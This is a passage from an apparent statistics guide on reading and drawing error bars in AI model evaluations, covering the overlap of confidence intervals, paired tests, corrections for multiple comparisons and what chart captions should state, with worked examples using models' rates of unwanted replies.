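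Different comparisons within one study can need different confidence levels. Radean reanalysed research on whether mixed panels of Jewish and Arab judges in Israel treat Jewish and Arab defendants differently. Comparing incarceration rates needed 73.1 percent intervals, and comparing prison terms needed 67.8 percent intervals. Radean also surveyed 97 articles that two political science journals published in 2016. Two of the articles used 83.5 percent intervals, and neither mentioned whether the estimates were normal, independent and equally precise.

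Unequal standard errors matter more when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.85, the right confidence level is 41 percent if the standard errors are equal, 59 percent if one is twice the other, and 72 percent if one is three times the other. Standard errors can differ on shared prompts when one model shows a behaviour on many of them and the other only rarely, because the second model's rates then vary less.

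Negative correlations make the 83 percent rule too lenient. They are common when a judge compares two models' replies side by side, since a win for one is a loss for the other. *ActReview* scores each comparison 1, 0.5 or 0 for its own system, so the opponent's score is 1 minus that number and the correlation is −1. If a chart showed both win rates with separate bars, the bars would need to be 95 percent intervals. With 83 percent bars, two equally good systems would appear to differ 17 percent of the time.

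### The running example

Models A and B answered the same ten prompts, with rates of 40 and 25 percent, and the paired test found a significant difference. The table shows what a reader would conclude from each model's separate error bars, all calculated with normal multipliers.

| Intervals | Model A | Model B | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, from prompt averages | 20 to 60% | 8 to 42% | Yes, by 22 points |
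| 83.4%, from prompt averages | 26 to 54% | 13 to 37% | Yes, by 11 points |
| 42.3%, from prompt averages | 34 to 46% | 20 to 30% | No, 4 points apart |
| 95%, all replies treated as independent | 33 to 47% | 19 to 31% | No, 2 points apart |

With standard errors of 10.3 and 8.7 points and a correlation of 0.85, z is 0.56, so the intervals must be drawn at about the 42 percent level for overlap to match the paired test, or about 46 percent with the t multiplier for ten prompts. At the 83 percent level, the bars separate only when A's rate exceeds B's by more than 26 points, whereas the paired t test is significant at a difference of about 12 points.

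The right confidence level would also fall if the researchers collected more replies to the same prompts, because that raises the correlation. It would be about 74 percent with one reply per prompt and about 33 percent with unlimited replies.

The last row of the table gives the same result as the paired test, but its method is invalid. Treating the replies as independent makes each standard error about a third of its proper size, so the test is too lenient. Comparing separate bars makes the test too strict because it ignores the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. These errors nearly cancel here, so the bars separate at a difference of 12.8 points, close to the 12.3 points that the paired t test requires. If A and B had answered different sets of ten prompts, there would have been no correlation to offset the first error, and bars of this length would separate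 in about a third of studies of two models with equal rates.

### Intervals that are too short

An overlap test accounts for uncertainty only through the lengths of the bars. If both bars are 20 percent too short, the difference needed to separate them also shrinks by 20 percent. At the 83 percent level, the overlap test has the same threshold as the ordinary test, so any shortfall in bar length produces extra false positives. The 95 percent overlap test can tolerate some shortfall because its threshold starts 41 percent higher.

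| Length of the bars, as a share of the correct length | False positive rate at 83.4% | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |

These figures are for large independent groups with equal standard errors. The percentile bootstrap causes a similar problem when there are few prompts. With eight prompts in each of two independent groups and roughly normal prompt averages, checking whether 83 percent percentile intervals overlap gives a false positive rate of about 9 percent. With 20 prompts per group, the rate is still between 6 and 7 percent. Using 83 percent t intervals instead brings it back to about 5 percent, even with eight prompts. The 95 percent percentile intervals are also too short with eight prompts, but checking them for overlap gives a false positive rate of only about 2 percent.

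Ignoring clusters causes far larger errors. In the comparison of money and health prompts, each group had 100 prompts with 20 replies each. If the researchers treated all 2,000 replies in each group as independent, the bars would be about a third of the correct length. When there was no true difference, the 83 percent bars would then fail to overlap in about half of studies, and the 95 percent bars in about a third.

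Near 0 or 100 percent, the ordinary formula can produce an interval with no length, as Bowyer and colleagues found in real results. Suppose two models answer separate sets of 20 prompts once each, and the first gives no bad replies while the second gives two. Its 83.4 percent intervals are 0 to 0 for the first model and 0.7 to 19.3 percent for the second. They don't overlap, so the rule indicates a difference, although Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts, gives a p-value of 0.49. If both models had a true rate of 5 percent, the 83 percent rule with these ordinary intervals would indicate a difference in 19 percent of such studies.

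Even ordinary 95 percent intervals can mislead here. When one model gives no bad replies and the other gives four, the intervals don't overlap, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11. Wilson intervals don't shrink to zero width when a model gives no bad replies. For zero and two bad replies, the 83.4 percent Wilson intervals overlap, running from 0 to 9 percent and from 4 to 23 percent.

### Adjusting the bars to the pair

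The most direct fix is to calculate z for the two estimates being compared and plot their intervals at that level. Radean calls these significance of differences intervals. Besides showing whether the difference is significant, they give its 95 percent interval. The lower end is the bottom of the higher bar minus the top of the lower bar, and the upper end is the top of the higher bar minus the bottom of the lower bar. For A and B, the unrounded bars in the third row of the table give 4 to 26 points, which is 15 ± 1.96 × 5.4.

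The formula assumes symmetric intervals built from standard errors, so it doesn't strictly apply to percentile intervals. In Radean's simulations with normal distributions, the gap between two percentile bars was larger than the formula allowed in 15 percent of cases, which can make a non-significant difference look significant. Radean's alternative finds the level by trial:

1. Find the 2.5th percentile of the difference. With a paired cluster bootstrap, this comes from subtracting the two rates within each resample.
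2. For a candidate value k, subtract the (100 − k)th percentile of the lower estimate from the kth percentile of the higher one.
3. Raise k from 2.5 until the two results match, and plot intervals at the level 100 − 2k percent.

The overlap method needs thousands of draws. Radean tested it on a borderline case, where it should find a difference half the time. With skewed distributions, it did so 50 percent of the time with 10,000 draws, but 77 percent of the time with only ten. The bootstrap can easily supply enough resamples, but they come from the same few prompts. The confidence level of the separate bars makes them agree with the bootstrap interval for the difference, but that interval is too narrow when there are few prompts.

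Radean also adapts the method to differences that are large enough to matter. To show that a difference exceeds some value m, the multiplier becomes

z = (1.96 × standard error of the difference + m) / (s₁ + s₂)

The result can be larger than 1.96. In the money and health example, showing a difference of more than 5 points would require 96.8 percent intervals, so a gap between two 95 percent bars would not be enough. Readers of safety evaluations often want to know whether a change is large, and they can't tell just from seeing 95 percent bars that don't overlap.

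Adjusted bars are a poor guide to each model on its own. A reader who mistook A's bar of 34 to 46 percent for an ordinary interval would greatly overestimate how precisely the study measured A's rate. Baguley suggests drawing two tiers on the same bar. The full bar is a 95 percent interval for the model's own average, and the inner marks show the interval for comparing models. With t multipliers, A's bar would run from 17 to 63 percent with inner marks at 33 and 47, and B's from 5 to 45 percent with inner marks at 19 and 31. This is the best version of the method for two models, provided the caption explains both tiers.

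Psychologists have a simpler adjustment for repeated measurements of the same people. *Correlation-adjusted standard errors and confidence intervals for within-subject designs* (Cousineau, 2019) multiplies each standard error by √(1 − r), where r is the average correlation between the repeated measurements. In one example, ten people recalled words after seeing them for one, two or five seconds. They recalled an average of 11 words after one second and 13 after two. The ordinary 95 percent interval for the one-second average is 6.9 to 15.1, which includes 13. But the average correlation is 0.98, and nine of the ten people recalled more words after two seconds than after one. The adjusted interval is 10.2 to 11.8, which excludes 13.

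Cousineau's intervals include an extra factor of √2, and two averages count as different when one lies outside the other's interval, even if the intervals overlap. A reader who applied the overlap test to them would again be too strict. The adjustment also gives too many false positives when the variances differ, unless the researcher corrects for this. This matters for evaluation data because rates near zero vary less between prompts than rates near 50 percent.

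### Intervals with proved error bounds

*Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (Mathieu, 2025) keeps the overlap test but changes the intervals. The method requires two independent samples of scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1, but not normality or known variances.

Mathieu builds each interval from imaginary bets. For every candidate value c of the true average, one gambler bets that the scores will tend to fall above c, and another bets that they will tend to fall below it. After each score x, the first gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + w(x − c) and the second's by 1 − w(x − c), where w sets the stake. If c is the true average, the bets are fair and neither gambler is likely to become rich. The interval therefore keeps every c for which half the larger fortune stays below 1/α, with α = 0.1 for a 90 percent interval. A standard result about fair bets implies that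 the interval contains the true average with probability at least 1 − α.

The overlap test on two such intervals has a false positive rate of at most 2α. Mathieu proves a tighter bound, which in large samples is about α^1.5 for each direction of error, or 6 percent in total for 90 percent intervals. A sequential version lets researchers check the intervals as results arrive and stop when they separate, a practice that would invalidate ordinary intervals.

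Mathieu notes that the fixed-size test is less powerful than a standard two-sample test and has no guarantee of detecting real differences in small samples. In Mathieu's simulation with 1,000 yes-or-no scores per group, the false positive rate was 0.1 percent, far below the bound. The test detected a difference between true rates of 50 and 60 percent in 85 percent of runs, while an ordinary test would detect it more than 99 percent of the time. With 50 scores per group, the intervals for observed rates of 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 points, would only just separate, whereas an ordinary test needs a gap of about 20 points. These intervals suit large automated comparisons on unrelated prompts, but not a study with a few dozen prompts.

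### Plotting the difference

For two models, the simplest fix is to plot the difference. The chart would show a line at zero and one bar for A minus B, from 3 to 27 points. This paired t interval accounts for the correlation, the unequal standard errors and the small number of prompts. In earlier work, Cumming and Sue Finch also advised readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest.

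Radean objects that a difference alone hides the underlying values, since a change of 1 could be a doubling from 1 or a 1 percent rise from 100. Showing the separate estimates as well gives readers two sets of results, and they may go back to checking whether the bars overlap. Giving both rates in the text or a table solves the first problem. The second is a smaller risk than asking readers to interpret a 42 percent interval, so the difference plot is the better choice whenever the researchers know which comparison matters.

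### When to read overlap at all

A reader with a published chart can decide what its bars support in five steps:

1. Look for an interval or test of the difference. If the study reports one, or publishes the scores needed to calculate it, use that and ignore the overlap.
2. Check what the bars represent. If the chart doesn't state their level, or if they treat replies to the same prompt as independent, draw no conclusion from them.
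3. Check for bars that are likely to be too short. With fewer than about 20 prompts, rely only on t intervals or another method suited to small samples. With rates near 0 or 100 percent, look for Wilson intervals or similar.
4. If both models answered the same prompts, accept a gap between 95 percent bars as evidence of a difference. Treat overlap as uninformative at 95 or 83 percent.
5. If the prompts were unrelated, combine the arms of the 95 percent bars as √(w₁² + w₂²) and compare the result with the difference. Read overlap directly only if the bars are 83 or 84 percent intervals and neither is more than twice as long as the other.

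## Showing and testing many models at once

Most published evaluations compare more than two models, which adds two problems. First, the confidence level at which interval overlap matches a proper test differs from pair to pair, so no single level is right for the whole chart. Second, each extra pair adds another chance of a false positive, and six models make 15 pairs.

Suppose six models have the same true rate, answer separate sets of prompts and have equal standard errors. The 83.4 percent intervals suit these conditions, so each pair has a 5 percent chance of not overlapping. The chance that at least one of the 15 pairs doesn't overlap is 37 percent. (It would be 54 percent if the comparisons were independent, but they share models.) With ten models and 45 pairs, it is 63 percent. With 95 percent intervals, the chance for six models is only 6 percent, because the stricter test happens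 to offset the effect of making 15 comparisons.

If the six models answer the same prompts and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 83.4 percent rule also gives about a 6 percent chance of at least one false positive, but only because it is too strict for each pair. Paired tests correct that strictness, which raises the chance back to 37 percent. The analysis therefore needs both paired tests and a separate correction for multiple comparisons.

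### One level for several pairs

Adding two models to the running example shows the first problem. Models C and D also give 20 replies to each of the ten prompts. C shows the unwanted behaviour 12, 0, 8, 2, 10, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0 times, a rate of 20 percent. D shows it twice on prompt 8 and eight times on prompt 10, a rate of 5 percent. C shows the behaviour on different prompts from the other models, so its correlation with each of them is negative.

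For each pair of models, the table gives the paired t test and the confidence level at which checking the two intervals for overlap would match that test. The intervals use t multipliers for ten prompts.

| Pair | Difference | p-value | Level that suits the pair | 95% bars | 81% bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 35 points | 0.0019 | 76% | Apart | Apart |
| B and D | 20 points | 0.0085 | 68% | Overlap | Apart |
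| A and B | 15 points | 0.022 | 46% | Overlap | Overlap |
| C and D | 15 points | 0.16 | 91% | Overlap | Overlap |
| A and C | 20 points | 0.22 | 91% | Overlap | Overlap |
| B and C | 5 points | 0.74 | 92% | Overlap | Overlap |

A and B differ by less than A and C do, yet only the smaller difference is significant.

Goldstein and Healy dealt with this variation by averaging. For independent estimates, a multiplier of z gives a pair with standard errors s₁ and s₂ a false positive rate of

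2 × (1 − Φ( z(s₁ + s₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ))

and they choose the z at which these rates average 5 percent over all the pairs. Afshartous and Preston's version, which allows for correlation, averages the multipliers that suit the individual pairs. In the example that average is 1.46, which corresponds to 82 percent intervals. The false positive rate would then be 13 percent for B and C but under 0.1 percent for A and B. Armstrong and Poirier object that this leaves readers where they started, because they don't know which error rate applies to the pair they are looking at.

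### Testing first and drawing the bars afterwards

Armstrong and Poirier give up on using the bars as a test. The researchers run the proper tests first, then look for bars that display the results:

1. Test every pair with whatever method suits the data, and record which differences are significant.
2. For each candidate interval level, count the pairs on which the bars agree with the test, meaning that they are apart when the difference is significant and overlap when it is not. Keep the levels with the highest count.
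3. Pick one of those levels, for instance the midpoint of the range, and flag any pair on which the bars and the test still disagree.

The first step can include a fixed value with no sampling error, such as zero or a limit on harmful replies, so the bars also show which models differ from that value.

For models A to D, every level from 77 to 85 percent agrees with five of the six tests, and the procedure flags the pair A and B. No level agrees with all six, because the bars for A and B separate only below 55 percent, where the bars for A and C, and for C and D, also separate when they should not.

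The results were better in the paper's case study, the scholarship experiment mentioned earlier. It had five groups of respondents and three conditions, which differed in the students' relative grades. Comparing every pair of groups takes ten tests per condition, or 30 in total. The original 95 percent intervals misrepresented the results of seven tests. Intervals at any level from 81.7 to 86.3 percent, including the familiar 84 percent, represented all 30 correctly, even though the false positive rate at 84 percent varies from pair to pair.

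The design probably explains much of that success. The groups consisted of different people, so their estimates were close to independent, and the standard errors differed only moderately. When models share prompts, the correlations between their estimates can vary widely from pair to pair, so a chart of them will more often need flags. The level is also chosen for one set of results, so a new model or a new round of replies may change it.

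### Holm's correction

The procedure uses the test results from step 1 as they are, so any correction for the number of comparisons has to be made in those tests. Such corrections usually aim to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive among all the comparisons. Bonferroni's method divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

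Holm's method improves on this at no cost. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the example:

| Pair | p-value | Holm's threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.0019 | 0.0083 | Different |
| B and D | 0.0085 | 0.0100 | Different |
| A and B | 0.022 | 0.0125 | Stop here |

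The difference between B and D would have narrowly missed significance under Bonferroni. The rising thresholds keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent, however the tests are related. Suppose that m of the pairs truly do not differ. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m pairs are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of these m pairs has a p-value that low is at most 5 percent.

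A and B no longer differ significantly after the correction. If step 1 of Armstrong and Poirier's procedure uses the corrected test results, any confidence level from 77 to 85 percent represents all six pairs, and the flag disappears.

The data on A and B are the same as before, so whether to correct depends on why the researchers compared them. If they set out to compare A with B and added C and D for context, they can use the uncorrected p-value of 0.022. If they tested all six pairs and then wrote about the interesting ones, they need to correct for all six tests. Researchers who only want to know which of five new models differ from an existing one have five comparisons to correct for, instead of all 15 pairs. They should choose their comparisons before they see the scores.

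In a small study, Holm's correction can make it impossible for any difference to reach significance. With 15 pairs of models, Holm's first threshold is 0.0033. A sign-flip test cannot produce a p-value that low with fewer than ten non-zero differences, however large the differences are.

### Shaffer's method and Romano–Wolf resampling

Shaffer's method uses the fact that the pairs are logically connected. If A and D differ, the other five pairs cannot all be equal, because at least one of B's comparisons with A and D must then show a difference. With four models, at most three pairs can still be equal once one pair differs. The second threshold is therefore 0.05/3, or 0.0167, instead of Holm's 0.0100. (A and B would still fail, with 0.022.)

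Holm and Shaffer both guard against the worst possible relation between the tests. The Romano–Wolf procedure estimates the actual relation by resampling. In a study with shared prompts it works like this:

1. For each pair, divide the average per-prompt difference by its standard error to get a t statistic.
2. Draw whole prompts with replacement, keeping every model's replies to each.
3. For each pair, subtract the original difference from the resampled one and divide by the standard error within the resample. Record the largest of these values across all pairs, ignoring signs.
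4. Repeat many times. Declare a difference for every pair whose t statistic in step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.
5. Remove those pairs, recompute the maxima for the rest, and continue until no further pair passes.

The maxima show how large the most extreme comparison tends to be when no pair of models truly differs. If two models answer almost identically, comparing each with a third is nearly the same test, so the maxima are lower than they would be if the tests were unrelated.

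The gain is modest in ordinary cases. With six equally precise models and many prompts, the first cut-off is 2.85 standard errors, compared with 2.94 for Holm and 1.96 for a single test. Arawjo's simulations, which covered 3 to 20 conditions and 15 to 1,000 items, also show a modest gain in power, measured as the share of studies in which the truly best condition differed significantly from every other.

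| Correction | Family-wise error, yes-or-no scores | Power | Family-wise error, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. On samples from real benchmarks, Romano–Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8 percent with 10 items and 3.1 percent with 20. For yes-or-no scores, Shaffer is the safer choice for all the comparisons, even with 30 or more items, if any model has fewer than five of its rarer outcome, such as four harmful replies in 60. This will apply to many safety evaluations.

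Judging by the table, a team that already uses Holm loses about one percentage point of power by keeping it, and Holm needs no software. The Benjamini–Hochberg method had more power, 26.0 percent for yes-or-no scores, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared rather than the chance of having any.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The simulations only loosely support this cut-off, and the running example falls below it. The simulations used one reply per item, so they don't directly test a study that averages 20 replies to each prompt, although such averages resemble the continuous scores.

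### Simultaneous intervals

A correction can apply to intervals as well as to p-values. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, in 95 percent of studies, every one of them contains its true difference. The Šidák method does this by raising the confidence level of each interval. If 15 intervals were independent and each had coverage c, all 15 would contain their true differences with probability c¹⁵, and setting this to 0.95 gives c = 99.66 percent. In large samples, this raises the standard error multiplier from 1.96 to 2.93, which makes each interval about 50 percent wider.

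With the six pairs in the running example, each interval needs a level of 99.15 percent. At that level, the interval for A minus B runs from −3 to 33 points instead of 3 to 27, and the interval for A minus D runs from 8 to 62.

For studies with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends applying the Šidák correction to an interval that already works for a single pair. These are Bonett–Price for yes-or-no scores and logit-t for continuous ones. The correction widens an interval but does not make an unreliable one reliable. With 15 yes-or-no items, all the Šidák intervals contained their true values in 99.5 percent of simulated studies, compared with 78 percent for simultaneous intervals from a bootstrap of the largest t statistic.

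Arawjo used real data to compare these methods with reading a chart by eye. A small model sorted 120 support tickets into categories under eight different instructions, and Arawjo then drew samples of 20 tickets to see what a developer with only those would conclude. The highest bar belonged to an inferior instruction 43 percent of the time. Bars of one standard error separated in only 0.1 percent of the samples, so they did not help. About 90 percent of the time, at least one of the percentile bootstrap intervals for the 28 pairwise differences was wrong, even with the Šidák correction.

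All eight instructions were tested on the same tickets, so they could be compared using paired differences. With the Šidák correction, at least one Bonett–Price interval missed the true difference in only 0.6 percent of samples. But the intervals ruled out the worst instruction in only 3 percent of samples of 20 tickets, compared with 97 percent of samples of 80. A developer with 20 tickets therefore has too few to choose between eight instructions.

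*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* relied on separate intervals that did not overlap. If its models answered the same items, it could also have used simultaneous intervals for the paired differences, which could distinguish some models whose separate intervals overlap. GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, the overlapping pair discussed earlier, might remain indistinguishable. In a family of 15 pairs, their estimated paired p-value of about 0.02 would pass Holm's correction only if at least 13 other pairs had passed first.

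### What the bars on a chart stand for

Readers cannot apply any of this to a chart whose error bars are unlabelled. Besides the unlabelled bars from Scale AI and Anthropic described above, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives two cases of partial labelling. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system plus and minus standard errors, which is clear, but readers may mistake the 68 percent range for a 95 percent one. The research group Epoch AI labelled the bars in its interactive chart as standard errors, but only in two of the chart's views. METR labelled its 95 percent intervals, but drew them so faintly that a reader could overlook them. These are one researcher's observations from 2026, not a survey, and the charts may have changed since.

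Readers can misread error bars even when the bars are clearly labelled. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, studied how people read averages drawn as solid columns with error bars. According to Arawjo's essay, which summarises the experiments, readers judged values inside the column to be more likely than values outside it, as if the column contained the data. They also treated values within the error bar as possible and values beyond it as impossible, and they overestimated the size of differences.

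Correll and Gleicher's alternative was the gradient plot, which shows the 95 percent interval as a solid block of colour that fades out beyond its ends. People drew more accurate conclusions from it and did equally well with violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is. The original fade followed a t distribution. Arawjo proposes a version that works with any type of interval. Its colour drops to 20 percent opacity at the end of the 99 percent interval and 2 percent at the end of the 99.9 percent interval. The evalstats software draws nested 68, 90, 95 and 99 percent intervals in fading shades and leaves out the dot for the average, since the dot might encourage all-or-nothing readings.

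Gradient plots are a reasonable way to show how precisely a study measured each model. They do not help compare models on the same prompts, because a faded bar shows no more about the correlation between two models than a hard-edged one does. Arawjo has not tested the evalstats version on users and leaves open whether users would still ignore the uncertainty.

A chart can show comparisons by marking groups of models that the corrected tests do not separate. In the running example, after Holm's correction, A, B and C form one group, and C and D form another. C belongs to both because the study measured its differences from the other models too imprecisely to separate it from any of them. Printing a letter for each group beside the bars (a for A and B, ab for C, b for D) shows all six test results. The caption should explain that models sharing a letter are not necessarily equal.

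### What a caption must state

A reader needs the interval's level, the method that produced it, the unit that the method resampled or averaged over, the numbers of prompts and replies, and whether the models answered the same prompts. For the running example, a sufficient caption would be:

*Bars are 95 percent t intervals calculated from prompt averages (10 prompts, 20 replies per prompt from each model). All models answered the same prompts, so overlapping bars do not show that two models are alike. Models that share a letter do not differ significantly in paired t tests with Holm's correction for six comparisons.*

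The unit matters most, because it decides whether a "95 percent bootstrap interval" for model A is 10 points wide or nearly 40.
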